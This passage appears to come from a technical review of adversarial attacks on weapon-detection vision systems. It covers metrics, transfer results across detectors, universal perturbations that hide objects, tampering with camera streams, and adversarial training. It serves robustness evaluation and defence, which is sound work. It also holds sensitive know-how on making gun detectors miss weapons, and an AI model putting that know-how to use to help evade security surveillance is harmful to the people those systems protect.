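Most studies, like *CCTV-Gun*, count a predicted box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. This is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

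Under this rule, a shift of a few pixels can turn the detection of a small object into a miss. The average handgun in the real crime footage of *CCTV-Gun* is about 16 pixels across. If an attack shifts a 16 by 16 box sideways by six pixels, the IoU drops to 160 ÷ 352 ≈ 0.45. The scoring software then counts one missed gun and one false detection, even though the alarm still goes off and the box is on the gun.

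Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, found that mAP can overstate the success of attacks that try to hide pedestrians from self-driving cars. In some of their example images, a patch pushed mAP to nearly zero although the detector still drew a box on every person. Sometimes the patch had broken one good box into several partial ones, and sometimes the only remaining box covered just the upper body. A car would brake in either case. The usual attack success rate has the same flaw because it relies on the same overlap rule as mAP. Of nine earlier patch attacks they list, eight were evaluated with mAP, and five of those with no other metric.

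The practical attack success rate has been proposed as a stricter measure. By this measure, an attack on a person succeeds only if no predicted box touches that person, and an attack on an image succeeds if at least one person in it goes undetected.

A weapons detector would need a slightly different version of this measure. Many systems also draw boxes around people, and the box around a gunman overlaps his gun, so only weapon boxes should count. The rule for whole images should also be reversed. A car must detect every pedestrian, but one detected rifle is enough to raise the alarm, so an attack on an image with two rifles succeeds only if it hides both.

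Winter and colleagues found that studies define "success" so differently that their success rates can't be compared directly. The table lists three of the definitions they discuss, along with the one from Cao and colleagues.

| Attack or measure | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| EBAD (mislabelling) | The detector gives the object the wrong label that the attacker chose, in a box with an IoU above 0.3 |
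| ASC (vanishing) | No correct box has both an IoU above 0.5 and a confidence above a threshold that depends on the detector |
| ShiftAttack (misplaced boxes) | The object has no correct box, but a false positive box with the same label still overlaps it |
| Practical attack success rate | At least one person in the image has no box touching them |

If the only box on a gun after an attack has the label "gun" and an IoU of 0.4, the attack has succeeded under the ASC definition. It has failed under the EBAD definition because the label is right, and under the practical definition because a box touches the gun.

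The term "false positive rate" can also mislead. Winter and colleagues define it, for fabrication attacks, as the share of all predicted boxes that are false. This share can rise even when the number of false boxes stays the same. If a detector draws 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones, the rate is 10%. If a vanishing attack then removes 60 of the correct boxes, the rate becomes 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The rate also doesn't account for how many images the detector examined. An operator needs to know the share of harmless images that set off an alarm, which is what "false alarm rate" means below.

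### Separating lost objects from wrong labels

A detector's mAP can fall because it misses objects or because it mislabels them. Winter and colleagues introduce two measures to separate these errors, both with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

The first, APloc, is the average precision after merging all classes into one. A knife labelled as a pistol counts as correct as long as the box is in the right place, so APloc falls when objects vanish or phantom ones appear. The second, the classification success ratio (CSR), takes the most confident sufficiently overlapping box for each real object and checks its label:

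CSR = Σ TP_c ÷ N_GT

where TP_c is the number of objects of class c that the detector both located and labelled correctly, and N_GT is the number of real objects in the whole test set. Their results with EBAD, a mislabelling attack, show the separation at work, since on YOLOv3 it cut CSR by 51.0% and APloc by only 19.5%.

CSR still depends partly on localisation, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of localisation failures. Its formula divides by all real objects, including those the detector didn't find. Suppose a scanner finds and correctly labels 80 of 100 prohibited items. If an attack makes it either miss or mislabel 40 of those 80, CSR drops from 80% to 40%. Only APloc distinguishes the two cases, so anyone reading CSR needs APloc as well. Dividing by the number of objects located would give a purer measure of labelling.

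APloc and CSR add almost nothing for a detector with only one class, such as "weapon", because APloc is then identical to mAP and CSR is the same as recall. They are more useful for baggage scanners that distinguish between many kinds of item.

### Measuring the size of the change

A success rate means little unless the study also reports the size of the change, because an attack that blacks out the whole image will hide any gun. Most studies measure this size with a norm, which reduces the change δ to one number. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is the overall length of δ, calculated as the square root of the summed squares. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the budget ε usually limits this norm.

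Another common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared change per value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. As the MSE is just the L2 norm squared and divided by the number of values, PSNR contains no information that L2 doesn't already give for images of the same size.

The figures below compare two changes to a 640-by-640-pixel colour frame. One shifts every value by 2 levels out of 255, and the other shifts the values in one 13-by-13-pixel square by 100 levels.

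| | Every value by 2 | Small square by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 409,600 | 169 |
| L2 | 2,217 | 2,252 |
| L∞ | 2 | 100 |
| PSNR | 42.1 dB | 42.0 dB |

The two changes are nearly the same size when measured by L2 and PSNR, but nobody would notice the first, while the second is a visible blotch big enough to cover most of a distant handgun.

Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much one can learn about an attack from the norms. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations on 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and kept the 18,062 altered images that fooled the classifier. They then passed these images through MagNet and Squeezer, two programs designed to flag attacked images. Two of the images had L2 norms of 10.717 and 10.728, and their other norms were also nearly equal. Both programs flagged the second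 image, but neither flagged the first. In another pair, both L2 norms were 33.87 and the outcomes were again opposite.

The team then trained a simple model to predict from the measurements alone whether each program would flag an image.

| Measurements used | Accuracy for MagNet | Accuracy for Squeezer |
|---|---|---|
| L0 alone | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| L∞ alone | 0.761 | 0.785 |
| L2 alone | 0.833 | 0.823 |
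| Best single image-quality measure (a variant of PSNR) | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| Four norms together (L0, L1, L2, L∞) | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Eight image-quality measures together | 0.936 | 0.949 |

(L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.) This is good evidence against relying on a single norm, especially L∞, the most common choice. It is weaker evidence against norms in general, because the four together came within about three points of the quality measures. The accuracies may also be too high, because all the images derive from at most 100 originals and near-copies of the same picture probably ended up in both the training and the test data. When the team left one type of attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 1.0. The team predicted only whether the two programs detect an attack, and left predicting whether the attack fools the classifier for later work.

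Winter and colleagues extended the comparison to attacks on object detectors and added two measures designed to match human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both images into a trained network and measures the distance between the internal activations they produce, so identical images score 0. These are their averages for some of the attacks, with pixel values from 0 to 255.

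| Attack and stated setting | L∞ | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 44 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Attacks define ε differently. EBAD uses it to limit the total change, while CAA uses it to limit each step, so at ε = 10 CAA's largest change averages 44. L∞ is also a poor guide to visibility. PhantomSponges has three times the L∞ of EBAD at ε = 30, but is much less conspicuous by LPIPS. L2 ranks the six attacks in the same order as LPIPS except for one swapped pair.

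OSFD has the lowest L∞ in the table, but its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues call this their most compelling case against L∞, but it is less clear than they suggest, because OSFD resizes the images and the team resized them back before measuring L2, SSIM and LPIPS. In a 500 by 375 pixel photograph, a common size in their test collection, changes of at most 7 levels can't produce an L2 norm above 5,250. The measured average was 8,256, so the resizing must account for part of it and may well have raised the LPIPS too.

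From looking at the images, the team suggests, as a rough and untested guide, that people hardly notice a change with an LPIPS below 0.2 and can see artefacts above 0.3. LPIPS varied a lot between images under the same attack (for CAA at ε = 30, the average was 0.31 and the standard deviation 0.13), so an attack with an acceptable average may still leave obvious marks on some frames. Visibility probably matters less for vanishing attacks if staff look at the video only to check alerts.

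### From one budget to a curve

A result at a single ε can be misleading, because one model may do better against small changes and another against large ones. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends plotting accuracy against ε. It also recommends a curve of accuracy against the number of attack steps. If one defence fails after 10 steps and another only after 100, both end with zero accuracy, but the second takes more work to defeat.

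*Adversarial Frontiers* computes the budget curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The robust accuracy at any budget ε is then the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so each budget doesn't need a separate attack.

The area under the curve turns it back into a single number. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, call this the robustness index:

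RI = (1 ÷ ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_max

The index is the average accuracy over all budgets up to ε_max. Classifiers with the same index can perform very differently at a given budget. If ε_max is 8, a gun classifier that keeps an accuracy of 80% up to ε = 4 and then drops to zero has an index of 40%, and so does one that stays at 40% throughout. The first is twice as accurate against an attacker limited to ε = 4, but useless against one who can exceed that limit. The index also depends on the choice of ε_max. If ε_max were 4, the first classifier's index would be 80%.

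A curve of accuracy against ε is only as reliable as the attack used to produce it. When a stronger attack appears to do less damage than a weaker one, the most likely cause is a badly configured test. On a phishing dataset, Rajhans and Khawarey found that accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell from about 0.91 to 0.30 under the one-step FGSM attack but only to about 0.72 under PGD, which should be the stronger of the two. They attribute this to the way PGD's projection interacts with the scaling of their data. A simpler explanation is that they gave PGD 10 steps of 0.01, so it could change each value by at most 0.1, even when ε allowed 0.3.

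### The worst case over several attacks

Different attacks often succeed on different images. Suppose the detector still finds 60 of the 200 guns under one attack and 70 under a second, but only 25 under both. An attacker who can try both and keep the better result hides 175 guns, so the worst-case miss rate is 87.5%, although neither attack alone gets above 70%. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends counting an image as robust only if every attack on it fails.

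Measuring the worst case for each image suits digital attacks, in which the attacker can compute a new change for each frame. It overstates the danger from a printed patch, because the attacker has to choose one pattern in advance and wear it in every frame.

The standard tool for classifiers is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built to remove the kind of configuration error described above. It combines four attacks:

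- a version of PGD that sets its own step size and raises the usual training loss
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients and sends the model up to 5,000 queries

The self-adjusting version of PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

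The second loss deals with overconfident models. When a model gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On one published defence, this happened for almost every pixel. Dividing the model's raw class scores by a constant changed none of its decisions but brought the gradients back, and the attack then worked much better. The replacement loss compares the raw scores z directly:

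−(z_correct − z_best wrong) ÷ (z_highest − z_third highest)

Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so overconfidence no longer blocks the attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the reduction was more than 10%. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to assess more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It was still a popular benchmark in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images per model.

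AutoAttack can't be applied directly to weapons detection because it is designed for models that assign one label per image, whereas a detector outputs many boxes. Even a classifier with only two classes, "gun" and "no gun", is a problem because one of AutoAttack's loss functions requires a third-highest class score. Anyone testing such a model has to replace that component, which makes the result no longer comparable with the leaderboard.

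### The miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate

The people who run a detector usually set its threshold according to how many false alarms the staff can handle. The most useful test sets the threshold the same way. The tester runs the detector on ordinary footage without guns and chooses the threshold that gives the tolerable false alarm rate. With that threshold fixed, the tester measures the miss rate on images with guns, both clean and attacked, and the false alarm rate on harmless images after a fabrication attack.

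Holding the false alarm rate constant also makes comparisons between detectors fair. Suppose a developer retrains the detector from the first example and reports that its miss rate under attack has dropped from 70% to 45%. The new model may be more robust, or it may just give higher scores to everything. Higher scores would have the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, which in the example produces ten times as many false alarms. If the two models were compared at the same false alarm rate, raising every score would not reduce the miss rate.

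*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) argues that mAP and mean average recall are not enough to measure the three kinds of patch attack it tests, so it adds the rates of true and false positives. It also checks whether the boxes an attack produces have a plausible size, since a separate anomaly-detection program would probably catch an absurdly small one.

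The main obstacle is the amount of harmless footage such a test requires. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless image in a million, a tester needs about three million harmless images with no false alarms, and more if many of them are nearly identical frames from the same camera. Only about 440 of Dumitru and Spînu's 2,191 test images contained no weapon. Even a perfect result on 440 images shows only that the false alarm rate is probably below about 0.7%. At that rate, one camera analysed once a second could produce about 600 false alarms a day.

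The share of images a detector misses also differs from the share of incidents it misses. Suppose a gun is in view for ten frames and the attack makes the detector miss it in 70% of frames, independently each time. If one detection raises the alarm, the system fails to raise it 3% of the time, but if the alarm requires three detections in a row, the system fails 84% of the time. Real frames aren't independent, because an attack that works in one frame will often work in the next, so only a test on whole video clips, using the site's own alarm rule, gives a reliable figure.

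## Attack experiments on digital images

Researchers who test attacks on digital images control every pixel and can repeat a test exactly, so they can compare attacks and detectors more easily than with printed patches or objects. The attacks below targeted detectors of vehicles, people and everyday objects, so the results may differ for weapons. One experiment used a gun detector, but it tested ordinary image damage rather than attacks.

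Researchers seem to rarely test attacks on weapon detectors. Winter and colleagues list 39 attacks on object detectors and the images used to test them. Most of the images are everyday photographs, street scenes, pedestrians or aerial views, and none of the named collections is of weapons. The list is incomplete (it omits *X-Adv*, the attack on baggage scanners), and a few of the attacks were tested on custom images.

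### Four attacks on seven detectors

Winter and colleagues ran four published attacks under the same conditions. The detectors had learned from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the test images came from VOC2007, a smaller one with 20 classes such as person, car and dog. The attacks were:

- OSFD, which weakens the features that the network extracts from an object and strengthens those around it, causing a mixture of errors
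- EBAD, which makes the detector mislabel objects, and adjusts its perturbation by repeatedly querying a victim model and reading that model's loss
- CAA, which also causes mislabelling, and exploits context such as which objects usually appear together
- PhantomSponges, which adds one universal pattern to every image to make the detector report objects that aren't there

The team computed each perturbation with full access to one or two detectors and then tested it on all seven. The table shows the fall in mAP as a percentage of the clean score. An asterisk marks a detector used to compute the perturbation, so figures without an asterisk measure transfer.

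| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 30 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
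| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

OSFD did by far the most damage to detectors the attacker could not access. A perturbation computed on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of YOLOX from 87.5 to about 14, although it changed no pixel value by more than 7 levels out of 255. If gun detectors behave the same way, keeping a commercial model secret gives little protection when the model resembles a public one.

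These falls in mAP overstate how many objects the detector missed. Under OSFD, the mAP of YOLOv3 dropped to 6.6, but the detector still drew a correctly labelled box on about 26% of the objects. The mAP fell further because OSFD also creates false boxes. A gun detector degraded in this way would still find some guns, as long as their boxes scored above the confidence threshold, but it might also raise many false alarms.

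The benchmark includes no vanishing attack, the kind that would matter most at a school entrance, because the team found no recent one with published code. It is also a poor measure of false alarms, since none of its scores gives the number of false boxes per image. PhantomSponges lowered the mAP of YOLOv3 by only 16%, but it could trigger far more false alarms than that figure suggests.

Three of the attacks are also slow. On one graphics card, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At 30 frames per second, OSFD would take 22 minutes to process each second of video. Attacking a live stream would require a faster method or a universal pattern.

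### How well transformers resist

Three of the seven detectors tested by Winter and colleagues contain a transformer, but only DINO, which uses transformers throughout, resisted the attacks well. DETR places a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone (the part of the network that extracts features), and Mask R-CNN uses one as its backbone. OSFD computed on YOLOv3 cut the mAP of DETR by 89.5% and that of Mask R-CNN by 85.5%. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that current attacks fail to transfer to modern detectors based on transformers.

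DINO was the only resistant model, so it's hard to tell what made it resistant. It was also the most accurate detector on clean images. The three most accurate detectors lost the least under CAA and EBAD, with smaller losses for the more accurate ones, and the second of them, YOLOX, is a convolutional network. Newer training methods or a larger network could explain this pattern as well as the transformer does. Winter and colleagues also point out that DINO and YOLOX were never used to generate the perturbations.

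The choice of source model made a large difference. OSFD cut DINO's mAP by 15.4% when computed on Faster R-CNN, 27.3% on YOLOv3, and 40.2% on Mask R-CNN, whose backbone is from the same family as DINO's. (The paper's text gives 27.3% as the largest fall, but its table shows 40.2%.) This fits the theory that attacks transfer better between models whose gradients point in similar directions. An attack computed on a model more similar to DINO, or on DINO itself, might do much more damage, but the benchmark tested neither.

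AFOG, an attack published in 2025, shows that transformer detectors can fail badly when the attacker has full access to the model. It learns which regions of the image are most vulnerable and concentrates the changes there. When Winter and colleagues ran it on DETR with changes of up to 30 levels, mAP fell from about 80 to 13.2. But AFOG resizes the image before attacking it, and when the team resized the altered images back to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6. Using a transformer therefore doesn't in itself make a detector robust, but these results don't overturn the finding about transfer to DINO.

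Resizing matters in weapons detection because the software normally shrinks each camera frame before analysing it. An attacker who alters the camera's output needs a perturbation that survives the shrinking. An attacker who has broken into the detection computer could avoid this problem by adding the perturbation after the frame is shrunk.

An older attack, TOG, transferred poorly even between two implementations of the same detector, YOLOv3. Its vanishing attack cut mAP from 78.7 to 17.2 on the implementation it was designed on, but only from 75.8 to 66.9 on the other. With an attack like TOG, a copy built from a gun detector's published design may therefore still be a poor substitute for the real detector. OSFD transferred much better, so the poor transfer may be due more to TOG's weakness than to the detector's robustness.

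### One pattern for a whole video

The experiment closest to a security camera's situation used TOG with full access to the detector. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained YOLOv3 to find nine military and civilian vehicles (*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, 2024). They then computed a single pattern to add to every frame so that the detector would report nothing. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres from the cameras, which recorded visible light and mid-wave infrared by day and infrared by night.

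To choose a perturbation budget, the team trained a separate pattern for each of several limits and tested the patterns on the daytime infrared footage.

| Largest change per pixel | mAP | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 7/255 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 8/255 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

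The smallest change lowered mAP by a third without hiding any more vehicles. The pattern at 5/255 hid more vehicles than those at 6/255 and 7/255, even though it was allowed to change pixels less. Each pattern starts from random values, so part of the difference may be due to chance. The team chose 8/255 because patterns became easier to see from 9/255 upwards.

They then tested whether a pattern worked on footage it hadn't been trained on. A pattern trained only on vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced mAP at the seven other distances by 88.6% on average. The reductions ranged from 77.8% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres, where the detector had hardly worked even before the attack, with an mAP of 0.10. A second pattern, trained on one armoured vehicle and one SUV, reduced mAP for the seven other vehicles by 97.4% on average. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95% for both tests,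 but in the detailed results the median is 97% for vehicles and about 90% for distances.

Random noise with the same limit of 8/255 reduced mAP by less than 1%. The trained pattern reduced mAP by only 16% after its values were shuffled, which keeps the size of every change but destroys the arrangement. This effect is expected from the made-up linear gun score.

The attack was less effective on visible-light footage, which is what most school cameras record. A pattern trained on the same two vehicles reduced mAP for the others by 75% on average, but by only 55% for one armoured personnel carrier. Patterns also worked poorly on kinds of footage they weren't trained on. One trained on daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39% on night infrared and 29% on visible light, and one trained on visible light reduced it by 7% or less on infrared. The team trained a separate detector for each kind of footage,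 so differences between the detectors may have contributed to these weaker results.

For a gun detector on a fixed camera, the results suggest that someone with a copy of the model could compute one pattern in advance and use it on guns and at distances that weren't in the sample. They don't show that the pattern would work at a new site, because all the footage came from the same database. Van Lier and colleagues also warn that rain or haze might weaken the pattern. YOLOv3 is an old detector, and the team doesn't know how well the method works on better ones.

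The pattern makes every object disappear from the output, which might alert an operator who is used to seeing boxes around people and cars. With a detector whose only class is "weapon", the operator gets no such warning, because the output is normally empty.

### Generated images and surveillance video

In the doctoral thesis *Adversarial Robustness in Video Surveillance* (University of Staffordshire), Aljaberi (2025) reports similar damage from a different method, a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real ones. Aljaberi fed the GAN photographs from VOC2007 and ran a YOLO detector on the images it produced. The detector had correctly found 4,287 of 4,528 people in the originals, but only 156 in the generated versions.

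The average "fooling rate" was 92% across ten classes, none of them a weapon. The thesis gives a rate of 81% for surveillance footage of streets and car parks. The figures for still images are equivalent to the miss rate in the earlier examples, since they include objects that the detector had missed before the attack.

This is weaker evidence than the two studies above, partly because a thesis doesn't go through a journal's peer review. Aljaberi also trained the generator to keep its images similar to the originals, which is looser than a fixed limit on each pixel. If the generator distorts a person beyond recognition, the detector is right to report nobody, but the person still counts as missed in the fooling rate. The detector also reported 3,581 objects in the generated pictures of people, and Aljaberi counts all but 156 of these as wrong. A weapons detector that made errors like these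 would keep raising false alarms.

It is also unclear how much the attacker knows about YOLO. In the thesis's outline of the training, the generator learns from the discriminator's output, not YOLO's, which would make this a black-box attack. CAA and EBAD transferred poorly, so a success rate above 90% would be surprising for a black-box attack unless the generated images differ a lot from the originals.

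### Ordinary damage to pictures of guns

A gun detector can also fail without an attacker. In *On the influence of artificially distorted images in firearm detection performance*, Corral-Sanz (2024) trained a YOLOv5 detector on pictures of handguns and long guns, then distorted the test images in five ways that were absent from the training images. The 892 test images show 1,024 guns, and the detector reported a gun when its confidence score reached 0.5.

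| Change to the test images | Guns found | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 848 (83%) | 73 |
| Strongest blur tested | 792 (77%) | 58 |
| Resolution halved, then restored by smooth interpolation | 774 (76%) | 53 |
| One black square covering 30% of the image | 760 (74%) | 240 |
| 1% of pixels turned black or white | 576 (56%) | 56 |
| Strongest darkening tested | 568 (55%) | 63 |
| Resolution halved, then restored by copying pixels | 485 (47%) | 43 |
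| 5% of pixels turned black or white | 157 (15%) | 22 |

Black and white specks reduced detection the most, particularly for handguns. With 5% of the pixels changed, the detector found 5% of the handguns and 25% of the long guns, down from 74% and 92%. The specks are easy to see, but a person could probably still recognise most of the guns.

Halving the resolution removed the same detail in both tests, but the detector found 774 guns after smooth interpolation and only 485 after pixel copying, which leaves the image blocky. The loss of detail therefore explains only part of the failure, and the rest probably comes from blocky edges that were absent from the detector's training images. An installer could cause a similar drop without noticing by changing how the video software scales frames.

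These results from a real gun detector also show why mAP can mislead. Changing 5% of the pixels reduced mAP by 42%, from 0.90 to 0.52, but reduced the share of guns found by about 82%. The detector probably still drew boxes around many of the missed guns, but with confidence scores below 0.5.

A computed pattern can remove more detections than random noise while changing the image less. Turning a random 1% of pixels black or white changes pixel values by a root mean square of at least 12.75 levels, and it made the gun detector lose about a third of its detections. The pattern from van Lier and colleagues changes each value by at most 8 levels, and it made the vehicle detector lose about 94% of its detections. The two experiments used different detectors and images, so this comparison is only rough.

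Random noise barely affected the vehicle detector, unlike the gun detector, but it was much weaker than the specks, and van Lier and colleagues had included some noisy images in training. Developers can probably fix part of the gun detector's weakness in the same way, by training on damaged images. Training on noisy images did not, however, protect the vehicle detector against computed patterns.

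Corral-Sanz also tested the detector on 100 unaltered images from a different firearm collection, with darker backgrounds. The detector found 59 of 104 guns (57%), missing about as many as it did with the lighter noise. A high miss rate at a new site therefore does not by itself indicate an attack. A study that attacks a gun detector should also report results for clean images from the same site and for random noise of the same size as the attack.

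### Who controls the pixels

An attacker needs access to the video itself to add 8 levels to one pixel and subtract 8 from the next across the whole frame; standing in front of the camera is not enough.

Van Lier and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access that an attacker needs. The attacker needs the model to compute the pattern, and could get it from an insider, by theft, or from captured or purchased hardware. Published models make this easier. Using the pattern requires access only to the camera or its output stream, which a malicious software update or a maintenance visit might provide. They consider a successful white-box attack on a well-protected military system unlikely but serious. A school's cameras are probably less well protected, though this also makes cruder attacks easier.

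An intruder who controls the video stream could freeze it or replay footage of an empty corridor. This hides the gun from both the software and anyone watching, and requires no knowledge of the model. A computed perturbation is more useful mainly when staff would notice a frozen or repeated picture, because it makes the detector fail but leaves the live scene visible. The perturbation can still leave traces. Van Lier and colleagues note that their pattern adds fine detail that a camera's optics might not produce, and that it can make losslessly compressed files larger.

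The perturbation also has to survive any later processing of the video by the system. Shrinking the frame largely defeated AFOG, and Winter and colleagues note that JPEG compression can weaken perturbations by accident. A test that feeds altered images directly to the detector skips these steps, so it may overstate the danger to a complete system.

Attack success rates measured on digital images could overestimate how well a physical attack would work, because changes in angle and lighting can weaken it. They could also underestimate it, because the per-pixel budget doesn't limit a physical patch or object. A gun detector that passed every digital test at ε = 8/255 could still fail when someone wears a brightly patterned jacket.

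The researchers attacked only object detectors. They did not test vision-language models, which take an image and a question and produce a text answer, so these experiments can't show how an attack would affect a system that uses such a model to check whether someone in a picture is holding a gun.

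## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Van Lier and colleagues included noisy images when training their vehicle detector, but it still failed against a computed pattern. Adversarial training uses attacked images instead of noisy ones. Developers attack their own model throughout training and teach it to give the right answers on the attacked images.

The experiments below tested image classifiers, mostly on small photographs, and none used pictures of weapons. They show how adversarial training behaves in general, but a gun detector may gain or lose more from it.

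### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, θ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where E is the average over the training images. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is ordinary training. If the worst loss on an image were close to zero, no permitted change could fool the model on that image, whichever attack produced it. In practice nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD and have to rely on better attacks not finding much more.

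The attacker can lower the linear gun score by at most ε × Σ|wᵢ|, which was 1.18 in the example. Training can reduce this drop only by shrinking the weights, and a weight is worth keeping only if its input contributes more than the attacker can take away.

In the earlier example with two measurements, the attacker's shift of 0.2 weakened measurement A but reversed measurement B. Adversarial training therefore reduces B's weight to zero.

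### One training step

For CIFAR-10, the collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and seven attack steps of size 2. One step of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Hold the weights fixed and take seven PGD steps that raise the loss.
4. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original, correct labels.
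5. Update the weights to lower that loss, and discard the attacked images.

The model's weights change during training, so each time an image comes up again, the attack starts again from a new random point. Attacked images prepared in advance would exploit only the weaknesses of the model used to make them.

The update in step 5 treats δ as fixed, although the most damaging δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. When δ already maximises the loss, a tiny change in the weights changes the maximum loss by almost the same amount as it would if δ stayed fixed. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds for these networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

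With ordinary training, a wide network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. Adversarial training reduced this to 87.3%, but the network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. It scored 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, so a test that reused that attack would have overstated its robustness by about four percentage points. Attacks built on other models were less effective. Accuracy was 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained robust copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used an ordinarily trained version of the same network.

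Adversarial training can require a larger network than ordinary training does. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks learned well from ordinary images. This could be a problem for detectors that run on a small processor inside a camera.

### Eleven times the work, and cheaper shortcuts

An ordinary training step computes one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. An attack with K steps adds K more gradients, for a total of K + 1. Ten attack steps therefore mean 11 gradient computations instead of one, so a two-day training run takes about three weeks. The slowdown is usually a little less than 11 times, because the attack doesn't need the gradients for the weights and the computer loads each image only once.

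Adversarial training requires extra computation before the system goes into use. The finished model has the same layers as one trained normally and processes each frame at the same speed, with no extra component to clean or check the image.

Training with the one-step FGSM attack reduces the work to two gradient computations. But Mądry and colleagues found that with a large budget, networks trained this way learned to recognise the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. These networks had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on unaltered images. With a small budget, the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM finds nearly the same changes as PGD, so the shortcut is more reasonable.

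Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made one-step training work much better by starting each attack from a random point. They also described a failure now called catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses partway through training while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. The single step usually moves each pixel to the edge of the budget, so the network can learn to classify those images correctly and still fail on smaller changes, such as 4 levels when the budget is 8.

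Developers who measure accuracy only against the training attack won't notice the collapse. They can catch it by running PGD on a few images at regular intervals, and go back to an earlier version of the model if accuracy drops.

Even when it works, one-step training tends to give weaker models. *RobustBench*, a standard comparison of robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a ResNet-50 trained with the one-step method at 26.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same table reached 35.0%, and its clean accuracy was also higher (64.0% against 55.6%). Other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

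### TRADES and the loss of clean accuracy

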